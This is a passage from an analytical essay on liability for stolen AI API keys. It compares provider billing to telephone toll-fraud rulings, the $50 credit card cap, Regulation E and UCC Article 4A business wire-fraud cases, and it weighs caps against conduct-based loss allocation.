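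The FCC used that distinction to divide the charges in *Ascom Communications, Inc. v. Sprint Communications Company, L.P.* (2000). Sprint wanted $818,865.70 for fraudulent international calls from at least 352 of Ascom's New York payphones. Ascom had taken precautions much like those of United Artists, but it had also signed a contract with Sprint and sent it the numbers of 110 of those phones. The FCC held that Ascom had ordered service for those 110 and owed the charges on them despite its precautions, but owed Sprint nothing for the others. Ascom calculated that this would reduce its bill to at most $245,764.84, although Sprint's records for one month were missing.

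Ascom could recover much of the loss from its local company, New York Telephone, which had sold it a blocking service for 310 of the phones. The service failed because the company had misprogrammed some of its switches. It discovered the error in July 1992 but didn't explain it to Ascom until October, and the fraudulent calls continued until December. The FCC found willful misconduct and made New York Telephone liable for the charges on those 310 phones. An AI provider that sold a hard spending limit, learned that it didn't work and didn't tell customers for months would be in a similar position. A provider that never offered a limit would be much safer, which creates an odd incentive not to offer one.

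Federal courts later accepted fairly modest precautions. The California Public Utilities Commission describes a 2007 case in which hackers called the Philippines through a Wisconsin paralegal firm's PBX, running up more than $10,000 in charges. The court refused to rule for AT&T without a trial because the firm's system had required a four-digit code. In 2008, an Indiana court ruled for the Ridge Company, which faced more than $27,000 in charges. Ridge had required staff to change their four-digit voicemail codes every 30 days. AT&T pointed out that Ridge had since moved to six digits, but the court answered that improving security after a theft doesn't prove the earlier security was unreasonable. In both cases, however, as with United Artists, AT&T was arguing that the company had become its customer by accident.

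Most AI customers have opened an account and accepted the provider's terms, so they resemble Chartways more than United Artists. Good security alone might not excuse them from paying. The closest match to United Artists is a company that has never used the AI models that intruders enable in its account. That company could argue that it never ordered the service, but the provider would answer that the contract covers the whole cloud account.

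In *What to do when telecom fraud occurs*, TransNexus, which sells software to prevent telephone fraud, says that the FCC ruled on five formal complaints about such fraud and that four of the rulings clearly favored the telephone company. That count overstates the telephone companies' success. It leaves out Ascom, and the five include United Artists and a 1998 case in which the FCC found that the telephone company's tariff was not explicit enough.

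### The warning rule that the FCC never adopted

Three months after ruling for AT&T in Chartways, the FCC questioned the system it was enforcing. In the November 1993 notice that opened CC Docket 93-292, it doubted that private action could solve every toll fraud problem or that the incentives to control fraud were as good as they could be. Customers who didn't know that they might have to pay for fraud were unlikely to guard against it. Telephone companies that lost nothing from fraud were unlikely to invest in preventing it.

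This is a serious problem for the argument that liability makes customers careful. Employees and directors of the health care provider that Keep ruled against testified that before the theft, they hadn't known toll fraud was a problem anywhere. A legal presumption that customers have read the tariff can justify making them pay, but it won't get them to change their access codes. Developers who published their Maps keys on Google's advice had no more reason to be careful.

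Being careful didn't always help customers either. Perkin-Elmer, a scientific instrument maker, told the FCC that it had lost $250,000 to unauthorized calls after adding access codes and reporting odd bills to AT&T. It said AT&T had promised a credit and then taken two years to finish its investigation. If that is accurate, Perkin-Elmer had little to gain from its precautions when the customer had to pay.

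The FCC tentatively concluded that a tariff was unreasonable if it held customers liable without recognizing the telephone company's duty to warn them. Telephone companies would have had to deliver the warnings, for example with their bills, and manufacturers would have had to print warnings on equipment packaging and explain the danger of leaving factory codes unchanged. The FCC also asked whether failing to offer protective services should count as an unreasonable practice, and whether the parties should divide losses according to who could best have avoided them.

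The FCC never made any of this a rule. When Gerri Murphy Realty cited the proposal eight years later, the FCC replied that it had never issued an order on the subject, so the proposal couldn't create a duty to warn. It added that it had decided Directel three years after the proposal without imposing such a duty. It didn't say why it had dropped the matter. A regulator may abandon a proposed rule for many reasons, including lack of time, so the FCC's failure to adopt this one doesn't show that it had changed its mind about the incentives.

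The FCC sometimes took a different position in individual cases. In a 1995 letter reprimanding a telephone company, it wrote that carriers had an obligation to prevent toll fraud. It added that it wouldn't hold a customer liable if the carrier was in the best position to prevent the calls and had failed to take reasonable steps. Keep refused to apply the letter to an ordinary business because she thought a carrier was in the best position only if the customer had bought screening or similar services from it.

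Spreading the losses across all customers would probably have been affordable. Industry and Secret Service estimates in the FCC notice put annual losses from all telephone fraud at between $1 billion and $5 billion, in an industry that billed about $175 billion a year. Covering all of it would have added between 0.6% and 3% to the average bill, and less after subtracting the losses that telephone companies already absorbed. The telephone companies replied that fraud would grow once its victims stopped paying for it. They may have been right, but nobody tested this on PBX owners.

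Leaving the losses with customers didn't end toll fraud. TransNexus lists a seven-person architecture firm in Georgia that lost $166,000 in 2014 and a doctor's office in Maryland that lost $2 million in 2015. These are extreme cases that a vendor chose, so they don't show how common such losses were. But they do show that, more than twenty years after Chartways, a risk that few small firms knew about could still cost them more than they could easily afford.

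### The flower shop in San Diego

State regulators could also review telephone charges, and one of them took a very different view in a small customer's case. In 2006, the telephone company Mpower billed its customer the Edelweiss Flower Salon in San Diego $1,043.13 for 17 calls to satellite telephones at $14.67 a minute. The next bill added $2,180.01 for 11 more calls. The owner, Natalja Stepanova, said that nobody at the shop had made the calls, and none of the numbers had appeared on its earlier bills. Mpower refused to give her a credit, cut off her service, and charged her $1,349.58 for ending the contract early.

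Mpower thought that if the calls were fraudulent, hackers had probably come in through the shop's internet connection and dialed out on its fax line. Mpower had supplied the modem, and the shop's computer had a firewall and antivirus software. Mpower had sent new customers a fraud warning, but it covered only PBXs and voicemail, and the shop had neither.

The contract required the customer to "adequately secure" its network and equipment against outsiders. Mpower argued that if anyone got in, the security was inadequate by definition. The California Public Utilities Commission found that this reading made Mpower the sole judge of its customers' security, and that a California court would find the clause unconscionable. The clause was in small print on a standard form that the owners had no apparent chance to negotiate. Mpower said the shop could have used another telephone company, but the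 commission answered that under California law, having other companies to choose from doesn't save an unfair standard contract. It ordered Mpower to refund anything Stepanova had paid for the calls and to stop trying to collect the rest.

The commission also rejected Mpower's claim that the FCC's rulings prevented a state from protecting the shop. It read federal law as having long held that a business with reasonable security shouldn't have to pay for unauthorized calls. That goes further than the rulings, since Ascom took what the FCC called reasonable precautions and still owed Sprint for charges on 110 payphones.

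Mpower behaved badly in ways that probably affected the outcome. Its fraud department found that six other customers had made similar complaints and that the same scheme had hit customers of other telephone companies, but Mpower told Stepanova none of this. It gave one of the six a credit after that customer began taking action that Mpower feared would disrupt its relations with other customers. The other five, who made less trouble, got no credit, much like AI customers who get no refund because their complaints never reach a reporter.

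The decision has limits as a precedent. An administrative law judge wrote it, and it became the commission's decision because neither side appealed. It doesn't cover sophisticated businesses that have negotiated their contracts. The commission also expressly left open whether telephone companies could ever make business customers pay for novel kinds of fraud. The decision rejected the argument that billing for the stolen calls broke California's law against unauthorized charges on telephone bills.

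Even so, the reasoning on unconscionability could help small AI customers whose contracts come under California law, since they have no more chance to negotiate than the flower shop did. The AI contracts are harsher than Mpower's in one respect, because a customer owes the fees even if everyone agrees that its security was excellent. But this also avoids the specific fault that the commission found, since a provider that never judges a customer's security can't judge it unfairly. A court would have to decide whether unlimited liability for a thief's usage, regardless of fault, is itself too one-sided.

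### Where API keys differ from a telephone switch

A business owned its PBX and could connect it to the network and turn on remote access without AT&T's knowledge or approval, whereas an API key is partly the provider's equipment. The provider decides which services the key can open, whether it expires and whether it can have a spending limit. The customer controls the laptop, the server, the code and the agent that uses the key. That control supports holding the customer responsible for a theft caused by its own mistake, such as METR's broken login page. It is a weaker reason to make the customer pay the full amount, because how much a thief can spend depends heavily on how the provider designed the key. A PBX owner could at least restrict the destinations that remote callers could reach, while METR had no way to set a limit on its key.

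Some telephone customers also used equipment from the company that billed them. Avnet and Mitsubishi told the FCC that they had relied on AT&T to supply and set up their equipment, and Mpower supplied the flower shop's modem. Google's Maps keys are a stronger example, because Google changed what the keys could do.

The Chartways ruling rested partly on AT&T's inability to monitor calls as they happened or tell which were authorized. An AI provider checks the key and identifies the account on every request, and measures usage for billing. In this respect an API key is closer to a calling card. AT&T checked the card against a database before connecting each call, and federal law limited the customer's liability to $50.

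The provider still can't know whether the account holder meant to send a request, but the telephone cases suggest that this matters less than it seems. In Chartways, Intrend, Community Health Group and Gerri Murphy Realty, the customer could say which calls were genuine, but AT&T noticed the fraud first each time. Customers who run AI agents may be even worse at noticing fraud. A flower shop could recognize strange numbers on its telephone bill, while heavy users of agents, like METR, may not know what their genuine usage looks like.

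A long-distance company had to pay other companies to carry each call. Allnet argued that if it had to forgive the charges for fraudulent calls, the local telephone companies should waive their access charges for those calls. Because of these payments, Mark Palchick, the lawyer TransNexus interviewed, advises victims to aim for a bill at wholesale cost. He says many telephone companies will accept that, and that it is probably unrealistic to expect them to go lower.

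An AI provider that runs its own model on its own computers doesn't owe anyone a fee for each stolen request, but it pays for electricity, and if its computers are full, the thief's requests may crowd out those of paying customers. A cloud platform that resells another company's model may owe that company a share, which makes its position closer to that of a long-distance phone company. In either case, the usage may cost the provider much less than the price it charges, so billing the full price could let it profit from the theft. Even someone who thinks the credential holder should pay could accept a bill at cost. The customer would still have a strong reason to protect the key, and other customers wouldn't have to subsidize the loss.

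AT&T's tariff bound its customers with the force of law, but the law also let the FCC declare the company's charges and practices unlawful if they were not "just and reasonable". In Ascom, the FCC warned that it wouldn't hesitate to investigate tariffs that limited a telephone company's liability to willful misconduct. The California commission applied a similar standard to Mpower under a state law that covers public utilities.

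AI providers don't file tariffs, and no agency decides individual billing disputes between them and their business customers. The lack of tariffs helps customers, because a contract doesn't have the force of law as a filed tariff does. A provider is also free to forgive a bill, whereas a telephone company generally had to charge the rate in its tariff. But a consumer group argued Stepanova's case, over a few thousand dollars, before a commission that could order a refund, and she won. An AI customer with a bill of that size would have to hire a lawyer, often to argue before a private arbitrator.

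## The view that the provider should pay above a small fixed amount

In the United States, federal law lets a credit card issuer charge the cardholder no more than $50 for a thief's purchases. A similar cap for AI accounts would make customers pay up to a small fixed amount for a thief's usage and leave the provider to bear the rest.

One argument for a cap is that the provider can stop misuse sooner than the customer can. Every request passes through the provider's systems, and it can turn off a key in seconds, while the customer often relies on billing reports that run hours behind. According to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the Brazilian tire shop got an alert two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. TechRadar's *$15K bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of receiving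 a billing alert, but Google's billing reports lagged so far behind that the charges had already reached $15,400.

In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer complains of a $6,909 bill for about a month of usage on an API key created during a live Google training session. The customer says that someone sent more than a billion requests with the key and that Google's systems rejected 99% of them with the error code for too many requests. If that is right, Google charged for the remaining 1% while rejecting the rest.

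Customers also can't prevent every theft by being careful. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) reports that hackers breached the hosting company Railway, then stole and used its customers' AI keys. Customers had to trust Railway with those keys to run their applications there. TechRadar mentions a Japanese company that had about $128,000 in unauthorized Gemini usage despite restricting access by internet address.

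A provider can spread a loss that would ruin one customer across all its customers. A 1% surcharge on customers who spend $180 a month would raise $21.60 a year from each, so about 3,800 of them could cover an $82,314 theft at list price. If thefts of that size hit fewer than one such customer in 3,800 each year, the surcharge would cover them, but only the providers know how often they happen.

The remaining argument concerns incentives, an issue the FCC raised about telephone companies in 1993. An AI provider that had to write off stolen usage would have a reason to compare the cost of better detection with the cost of the thefts.

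### How the $50 rule works

Congress created the rule in 1970 as part of the Truth in Lending Act, after banks mailed out large numbers of credit cards that nobody had requested. It is in section 1643 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. The $50 limit has never changed, although $50 in 1970 would be worth more than $400 today. Regulation Z, which implements the act, sets out the details in a section titled *Special credit card provisions*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, publishes the regulation with an official commentary.

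Under Regulation Z, the cardholder owes the lesser of $50 and the value of what the thief obtained before someone notified the issuer. The issuer bears any losses after that. Anyone can give notice, and reasonable notice counts even if it never reaches the right employee. If the same rule covered API keys, a security researcher who found a key in public code could end the customer's liability for later use by reporting it to the provider.

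The issuer can't collect even the $50 unless it meets several conditions. The card must be "accepted", which roughly means that the cardholder asked for it and received it, or has used it. The issuer must also have told the cardholder about the $50 limit and how to report a loss.

The requirement that the cardholder asked for the card would matter to people whose Google Maps keys began working for Gemini. According to the commentary, adding a credit feature that turns an existing card into a credit card counts as issuing a new one, which requires the customer's explicit request. A request for something similar isn't enough, so someone who asks for an overdraft on a checking account hasn't applied for a credit card with an overdraft feature. By analogy, the tire shop's owner approved Gemini for an internal tool but never asked for the old Maps key to work with it. Victims who had never used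 AI models until an intruder enabled them would have an even simpler defense.

The issuer must also provide a way to identify the person using the card, such as a signature, a photograph or a fingerprint. A magnetic stripe doesn't count unless the user must also enter a secret code. A cardholder therefore owes nothing when a thief shops online or by telephone using only the details printed on the card. America's Credit Unions' *Back to Basics*, guidance from a trade association, notes an exception for issuers that use another sufficient means of identification.

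An API key is more like a card number than a card. If courts applied the card rule to it the same way, most providers couldn't collect the $50 until they added a way to verify who was using the key.

The issuer also has the burden of proof when it sues a cardholder for payment. Under section 1643(b), reproduced in OpenJurist's *Liability of holder of credit card*, it must prove either that the cardholder authorized the use or that the issuer met all the conditions for charging the $50. By contrast, the customer with the $6,909 bill said Google's support staff told them that Google generally treats any usage as "valid usage" unless a direct error on its side caused it.

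Before charging a cardholder who reports unauthorized use, the issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation. It can compare the disputed purchases with the cardholder's earlier ones and ask for a signed statement or a copy of any police report. It can't automatically reject a claim just because the cardholder didn't supply one of these documents, but it can close the investigation if it has no other way to confirm the unauthorized use. An issuer that chooses to forgive the charges doesn't have to investigate.

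The rule defines unauthorized use as use by someone who is not the cardholder and has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. If a cardholder lends the card to a coworker who then spends too much, the cardholder owes the full amount unless the issuer already knew that the coworker's permission had ended. This exception could greatly affect customers who give their credentials to AI agents.

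### What the card networks add

Visa and Mastercard go further than the law. Visa's *Zero Liability Policy* requires issuers to replace money taken through an unauthorized transaction within five business days of a report. The refund is provisional, and the issuer can withhold or reverse it for gross negligence, fraud or late reporting. Mastercard's *Zero liability protection* covers customers who took reasonable care of the card and promptly reported its loss.

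Under these conditions, the cardholder's fault can still matter, but only to whether they owe nothing or some amount up to the legal maximum. A very careless American credit card holder might lose the networks' protection and still owe no more than $50.

### How far the protection reaches businesses

Most API customers are businesses, including many one-person businesses. The Truth in Lending Act generally exempts business credit, but section 1645 of the U.S. Code keeps the $50 rule in force for business credit cards. A company that holds a credit card therefore has the same protection as a consumer, unless the same issuer has supplied cards to ten or more of its employees. In that case the company and the issuer can agree to divide losses however they like, but neither can make an employee pay more than the $50 rule allows.

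An issuer can't use this exception with a business that is clearly too small to give cards to ten employees. The CFPB's example is a business with three employees. The law thus lets larger organizations negotiate over the protection but keeps small ones from signing it away in a standard form. AI providers' contracts don't distinguish between large and small customers in this way.

Visa's and Mastercard's policies are less generous to businesses than the law is, because both exclude certain commercial cards. Mastercard's US rule from 2014 excluded cards issued to organizations or for commercial purposes, except those in its small-business program. BankersOnline's *Visa's Zero Liability Policy w/ Business Client*, an undated answer to a banker's question, says Visa has extended its policy to small businesses' debit cards.

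Misuse by the company's own staff is a separate matter, since an employee with a company card usually has authority to use it. A Visa brochure on business cards describes a program that waives certain charges when a terminated employee misuses a card.

The ten-card threshold would need adjusting for AI accounts. A developer working alone might create 50 keys for 50 programs, so counting keys would put one person in the same category as a large organization. Counting employees would work better, although a company of five that runs thousands of agents might spend more on AI than a company of 500. A threshold based on annual spending might work best, because a customer that spends millions can usually negotiate.

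### Who pays when the cardholder doesn't

Most card payments also involve the merchant and its bank, known as the acquirer. The issuer repays the cardholder and then decides whether to dispute the transaction with the acquirer. If the acquirer loses, it normally takes the money from the merchant. Visa (2024) requires an issuer that has already billed the cardholder to credit the disputed amount before starting a dispute, so the cardholder doesn't have to wait for the outcome.

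Visa's rules then assign the loss largely according to who skipped a check. For a counterfeit card, the acquirer pays if the transaction needed the issuer's approval and nobody obtained it. Otherwise the loss usually stays with the issuer. Since the introduction of chip cards, an American merchant whose terminal can't read the chip has generally borne the loss from a counterfeit of a chip card. For online purchases the merchant usually pays, unless the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity through an extra step such as a code sent to a phone. When the two banks can't agree, Visa decides and can split the loss between them.

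Fees on ordinary purchases cover these losses. The merchant pays its bank a small percentage of each sale, and most of it goes to the issuer as "interchange". When the Federal Reserve limited interchange on debit cards in 2011, it let issuers collect 0.05% of each sale toward their fraud losses. Merchants recover the fees and their own fraud losses through higher prices, so all their customers contribute, including those who pay cash.

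An AI provider that sells its own models directly acts as both card issuer and merchant, because it checks the credential and supplies the service. It would have no separate merchant or issuer to dispute the charge with, so a cap would be simpler to run than the card system. A cloud platform that resells another company's models would have to agree with that company on how to divide the loss. The platform checks the credential, so the card precedent suggests it should usually pay.

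If a supplier such as Railway leaked the keys, the provider could write off the charges and then seek compensation from the supplier in one large claim, instead of each customer having to bring a small one. Visa can similarly make a bank cover some losses from unauthorized use that the bank or its outside contractor caused.

### The $82,314 bill under the card rule

Suppose a rule like this had covered the three developers in Mexico who were billed $82,314.44 after their Gemini key was stolen. They would owe Google for their own usage, which normally came to about $12 over two days. They would owe nothing for the thief's usage, because a key alone doesn't identify the person using it, and Google would absorb roughly $82,300. If Google had required further proof of identity and the thief had got past it, the developers would owe $50 of the thief's charges and Google would absorb the rest.

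The developers would be protected even if they had published the key by mistake. Google also couldn't rely on a contract that made the developers responsible for all activity, because a three-person company is too small to sign away the protection. A company with enough employees could have agreed to pay the whole bill, and Google would probably insist on that in its standard terms unless the customer had the power to refuse.

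The $82,300 loss is measured at list price, and supplying the computing probably cost Google much less. The cap also wouldn't cover other losses. If the thief had copied the developers' files, the card rule wouldn't have helped, because it limits only what a cardholder owes the issuer.

### Careless customers and faked thefts

The most obvious objection is moral hazard. A company that can lose no more than $50 may not bother to store its keys safely or check its usage. The statute does nothing to prevent this, because its cap protects even cardholders who are careless with their cards. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* points out that Regulation Z sets no deadline for reporting a theft either. A cardholder who ignores statements for months still owes at most $50.

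Customers would still have some reasons to be careful. A stolen key can expose files and private data, and revoking it can stop a company's products from working until someone installs a new key. But a hobbyist whose key only gives access to a model has little to lose beyond the capped amount. Leaks are already common, and a cap might make them more common.

Card issuers deal with carelessness partly by limiting how much a thief can spend. They set credit limits and can decline suspicious purchases. If customers' losses were capped, AI providers would probably respond similarly by setting a firm spending ceiling on each account. That would suit a team that spends $180 a month, but it might stop a company's overnight agents halfway through a job. As a compromise modeled on the ten-card exception, large customers could give up the cap in return for a higher ceiling.

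The cap could also be higher for gross negligence, such as leaving a key in public code after a warning. That would discourage the worst carelessness, but it would also give providers a reason to accuse customers of gross negligence, and small customers would again have to argue about security with a much larger company.

Some customers would also fake thefts. The card industry calls it first-party fraud when cardholders make a purchase and then deny it. In 2023, Visa attributed a change in its dispute rules to a "dramatic rise" in such fraud. The change lets merchants answer a claim with evidence that the cardholder took part in the purchase, such as earlier undisputed purchases from the same device or internet address. In October 2025, Visa began applying the rule automatically to US purchases that pass through its identity-checking service. Visa kept its zero-liability policy throughout.

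AI usage would be more tempting to steal this way than most goods. It needs no delivery address, and resellers that pool stolen access might pay for a key that its owner planned to report as stolen a week later. A customer could also run an expensive job and then blame a hacker. The provider would have useful evidence for checking such claims, including the internet addresses and times of the requests and perhaps the text of the prompts. For example, requests to write phishing emails would look odd on an account normally used to sort pictures of tires.

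That evidence has gaps. Agents often run on rented servers whose addresses change, and an intruder who takes over the customer's own server will send requests from its usual address. Some business customers arrange for the provider not to keep their prompts. Under the card rule's burden of proof, the provider would lose many unclear cases, so a cap for AI accounts might need to require more cooperation from the customer. A customer who refused to share server logs, for instance, could lose the cap's protection.

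Disputes cost money even when everyone is honest. Visa (2026) reports handling 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, though these include complaints about undelivered goods as well as fraud. That is fewer than one dispute for every 1,800 transactions, since Visa processes more than 200 billion transactions a year.

### Higher prices and lost access

A cap would probably raise prices, as defenders of the current contracts argue, but the increase would depend on how many thefts providers stopped. The bills that became public in 2026 came from systems that charged customers for stolen usage, and a provider that had to write off that usage might have cut it off much sooner. Multiplying today's thefts by today's prices would therefore overestimate the cost, unless the cap made customers so careless that thefts became much more common.

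Small providers could suffer more than their customers. Google can absorb $82,000, but a start-up that resells another company's model must pay that company for every stolen request, and one theft might bankrupt it. Small merchants already face this problem with card payments. One merchant who spoke in support of Visa's 2023 change said that losing a dispute meant losing the fee and paying a penalty, which could be "the difference between making payroll or not". A cap might need to exempt small resellers, or make the company that runs the model share the loss.

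Providers might also turn away risky customers, as Allnet thought telephone companies should be free to do. Credit card issuers also refuse many applicants. Almost anyone with a payment card can now open an API account within minutes. Identity checks or deposits would be hardest on students and on people in countries where identity checks work badly.

However, a provider can limit theft losses by setting a low spending ceiling, which costs it less than refusing customers. A provider that caps a new account at $100 a month risks roughly $100 on a stolen key, as long as its meter stops requests in time. Small firms that need heavy usage are the most likely to have trouble, since they would have to persuade the provider to take a bigger risk on them.

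### Proposals for a cap

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for a legal cap on what customers owe for stolen AI or cloud usage, and no bill to create one appears to be before Congress. The developers in Mexico asked Google for guardrails to prevent such charges, a smaller request than a rule about who pays when prevention fails.

The closest legislative idea came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to develop a strategy against cyberattacks. In 2020, it proposed making companies that assemble finished software products liable for vulnerabilities in them. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the plan would have made economic damages above $75,000 recoverable, up to 15% of the developer's annual revenue. Unlike the card rule, which limits what the customer pays, this cap would have limited what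 the vendor paid. The Mexican team's bill was above $75,000, but the team would have had to show that a vulnerability in Google's software caused the loss. The tire shop had a stronger complaint about Google's software, but its $14,000 in charges was far below the threshold.

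## The view that losses should follow each side's conduct

Under a liability cap like the one on credit cards, a customer who publishes a key and ignores a week of warnings owes no more than one whose supplier leaked the key. Under today's AI contracts, a provider that ignores its own fraud alarms can collect as much as one that acts on them. Several existing rules avoid both results by making the loss depend on what each side did. They differ over whose conduct matters, and most take less of it into account than one might expect.

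### Consumer bank accounts

The simplest rule depends on how soon the customer reports a theft. It comes from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements the Act, and covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases.

The rule had three limits as of June 2026, according to *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card or code is lost or stolen owes at most $50. One who takes longer can owe up to $500, a ceiling that also appears in the act itself, in the US Code (2011). Third, if a bank statement shows a thief's transfer, the consumer has 60 days from when the bank sent the statement to object. After that, the consumer can owe everything the thief takes from then until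 the consumer reports the problem.

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve's journal Consumer Compliance Outlook, gives an example. A thief steals a debit card on January 1, and the owner finds out that day but doesn't tell the bank. The thief takes $100 on January 2 and $600 on January 6. On January 30, the bank sends a statement showing both transfers. The thief takes another $400 on April 10, and the owner reports the theft the next day. The owner owes $50 of the first transfer, $450 of the second, which brings the total to the $500 ceiling, and all of the third, because it came more than 60 days after the statement. In all, the owner owes $900 of the $1,100 stolen. If the owner had called the bank on January 3, they would have owed only $50.

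The bank can't collect any of this unless it has told the consumer about the limits and how to report a theft. To charge for the later transfers, it must also show that an earlier report would have prevented them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, carelessness such as writing the PIN on the card doesn't increase what the consumer owes, and no contract can raise the limits. The bank must allow extra time to report if the consumer was in the hospital or on a long trip. Even if the consumer never calls, the bank may count as notified once it learns of facts that would reasonably lead it to suspect an unauthorized transfer.

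Regulation E would probably apply if a thief copied the bank login that a consumer had given to an AI agent and used it to take money, but it doesn't cover an AI provider's bill. A similar rule for API keys would be lenient toward customers who are slow to notice a theft, because the two-day reporting period starts only when they find out. METR didn't notice its stolen key for three weeks, but under such a rule it would have owed no more than $50 if it had reported the theft promptly after discovering it.

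But a reporting deadline can't prevent much of the damage when thieves spend as quickly as in the Brazilian tire shop's case. The part of the rule about what the bank already suspects could matter more. If a bank's systems had emailed a customer about suspicious activity, as Google's did in one of the forum cases, the bank would arguably have had notice from then on and couldn't have charged the customer for anything the thief did afterwards.

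### Business wire transfers

Regulation E doesn't protect businesses. Their wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law written in 1989, when business wires already exceeded $1 trillion a day, and later enacted by the states. Under Article 4A, who bears the loss depends mainly on how good the bank's security was.

A bank that carries out a payment order its customer didn't authorize must ordinarily refund the money with interest. Under the Code of Virginia's *Issue and Acceptance of Payment Order*, as it stood in July 2026, the bank can pass the loss to the customer only if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure for checking that orders are genuine. The bank must also prove that it followed the procedure, obeyed any restriction the customer had put on record, and accepted the order in good faith.

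A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's stated wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers generally use. The official comments to Article 4A explain that the procedure needn't be the best available. They make banks responsible for supplying a reasonable one because banks usually decide which procedures customers can use and are best placed to judge how well they work. Much the same is true of AI providers.

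A customer loses much of this protection if it refuses a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank offers, chooses another, and expressly agrees to be bound by orders the bank accepts under that one. The law then treats the chosen procedure as commercially reasonable too.

Even when the bank has done everything right, the customer can recover by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's own staff, equipment or information. If the thief did, the customer pays even if the leak wasn't its fault. The law makes an exception if the thief obtained the information with the bank's authority. By analogy, a business that put a Maps key on its web page because Google told it to could argue that Google had authorized anyone to read the key.

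A contract can't change most of these rules, although a bank can agree to bear more of the loss than the law requires. A clause making the customer responsible for all activity under its account, like those in AI contracts, wouldn't by itself make a business pay for a fraudulent wire.

States are still updating the article. Since June 3, 2026, New York has accepted electronic records where the old text required writing, according to the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025). Under Virginia's version, which the state amended in 2024, requiring an order to come from a known email address, telephone number or internet address is not by itself a security procedure. The Japanese company with the $128,000 Gemini bill had relied on a restriction of that kind.

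Article 4A also covers some honest mistakes. Suppose a company's agent sends the same payment twice. The company needn't pay for the duplicate if it followed an error-checking procedure it had agreed on with the bank, and the bank would have caught the duplicate by following the procedure too.

### Three thefts from business accounts

On January 22, 2009, the controller of Experi-Metal, a Michigan metal fabricator, clicked a link in an email that appeared to come from the company's bank, Comerica. He entered his login details and a code from his security token, a device that generates passwords, on a fake website. Over the next six and a half hours, a thief sent 93 wire transfers (the court's opinion also says 97) totaling $1,901,269, mostly to Russia, Estonia and other places that banks associated with online crime. To fund them, the thief created a $5 million overdraft in an employee savings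 account that normally had a zero balance. Comerica recovered all but $561,399.

In *Experi-Metal, Inc. v. Comerica Bank*, decided in June 2011, a judge in the Eastern District of Michigan held that Comerica's security procedure was commercially reasonable and that the bank had followed it. Comerica still lost because it couldn't prove good faith, which Article 4A defines as "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Nobody doubted its employees' honesty, but the bank also had to show how a bank dealing fairly would respond to such an attack, and its expert witness had no experience with online wires. The judge was inclined to think that such a bank would have stopped the thief sooner, given the overdraft, the destinations of the wires and Experi-Metal's history of only two wires in the previous two years.

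The second theft was from Patco, a small building contractor in Maine. In May 2009, thieves used an employee's password and the answers to her security questions to make six transfers totaling $588,851.26. Ocean Bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, and Patco lost the remaining $345,444.43. The bank's software scored each transfer for risk on a scale up to 1,000. Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214, and the thieves' transfers scored between 563 and 790 on the days for which the court gives figures. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores. Patco learned of the theft from a notice the bank sent by ordinary mail, which reached an owner's home six days after the first transfer.

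In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the bank's security commercially unreasonable. The bank had lowered the amount that triggered security questions from $100,000 to $1, so customers had to answer them for every payment. This gave password-stealing software on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers, and the questions no longer gave extra protection against suspicious transfers. The court criticized the bank for applying one setting to all its business customers when Patco made regular payroll payments and had never sent more than $36,634.74 at once. It also noted that other banks commonly used tokens or had staff check unusual payments.

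Patco's contract resembled today's AI terms. It treated use of the password as proof that Patco had authorized a payment, and it made the bank liable only for gross negligence, up to six months of fees. The First Circuit still judged the bank's security by Article 4A's standard. Rather than order the bank to pay, it sent the case back to the trial court to consider whether Patco had duties of its own and had neglected them, and suggested that the two sides settle.

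The third customer, Choice Escrow, was a Missouri company that held money for people buying property. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered to limit how much the company could wire in a day and recommended "dual control", under which a second employee had to approve each wire. Choice declined both and signed a waiver for dual control. In November 2009, Choice asked the bank to block wires to foreign banks. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign wires and recommended dual control again. Choice refused because one person was often alone in the office.

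In March 2010, a thief used a virus to get a Choice Escrow employee's password and imitate her computer, and sent $440,000 to Cyprus in a single wire. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit put the loss on Choice, the bank's customer. The court found that the bank's procedures were commercially reasonable, counting those that Choice had refused. It rejected the argument that a reasonable bank must have a person check every order for anything unusual. It also found that the bank had proved its good faith.

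All three thieves had valid login details. Choice Escrow lost its case because it had twice refused a control, offered by its bank, that would probably have stopped the theft. Ocean Bank's software had flagged each theft as suspicious, but the bank paid out anyway.

The two appeals courts treated spending limits differently, which matters for AI because limits are an obvious way to contain losses from a stolen key. The First Circuit agreed with the trial judge that a ceiling on a customer's withdrawals isn't a "security procedure" under Article 4A. In Choice Escrow's case, nobody disputed that daily limits were a security procedure, and the Eighth Circuit counted them in the bank's favor. A rule for API keys would need to specify whether spending limits count.

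Article 4A also tends to put the whole loss on one side. At about 11:30 a.m., J.P. Morgan Chase warned Comerica about suspicious wires, and at 12:24 p.m. Comerica flagged Experi-Metal's accounts to hold further payments. It had disabled the user's password but not the open session, so the thief kept sending orders until 2:05 p.m. Comerica caught or recovered all but one of those later wires, which was for $49,300. The other $512,099 of the loss came from orders sent before the hold. A rule that charged Comerica only for what it failed to stop after flagging the accounts would have left Experi-Metal with more than 90% of the loss.

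### Singapore's list of duties

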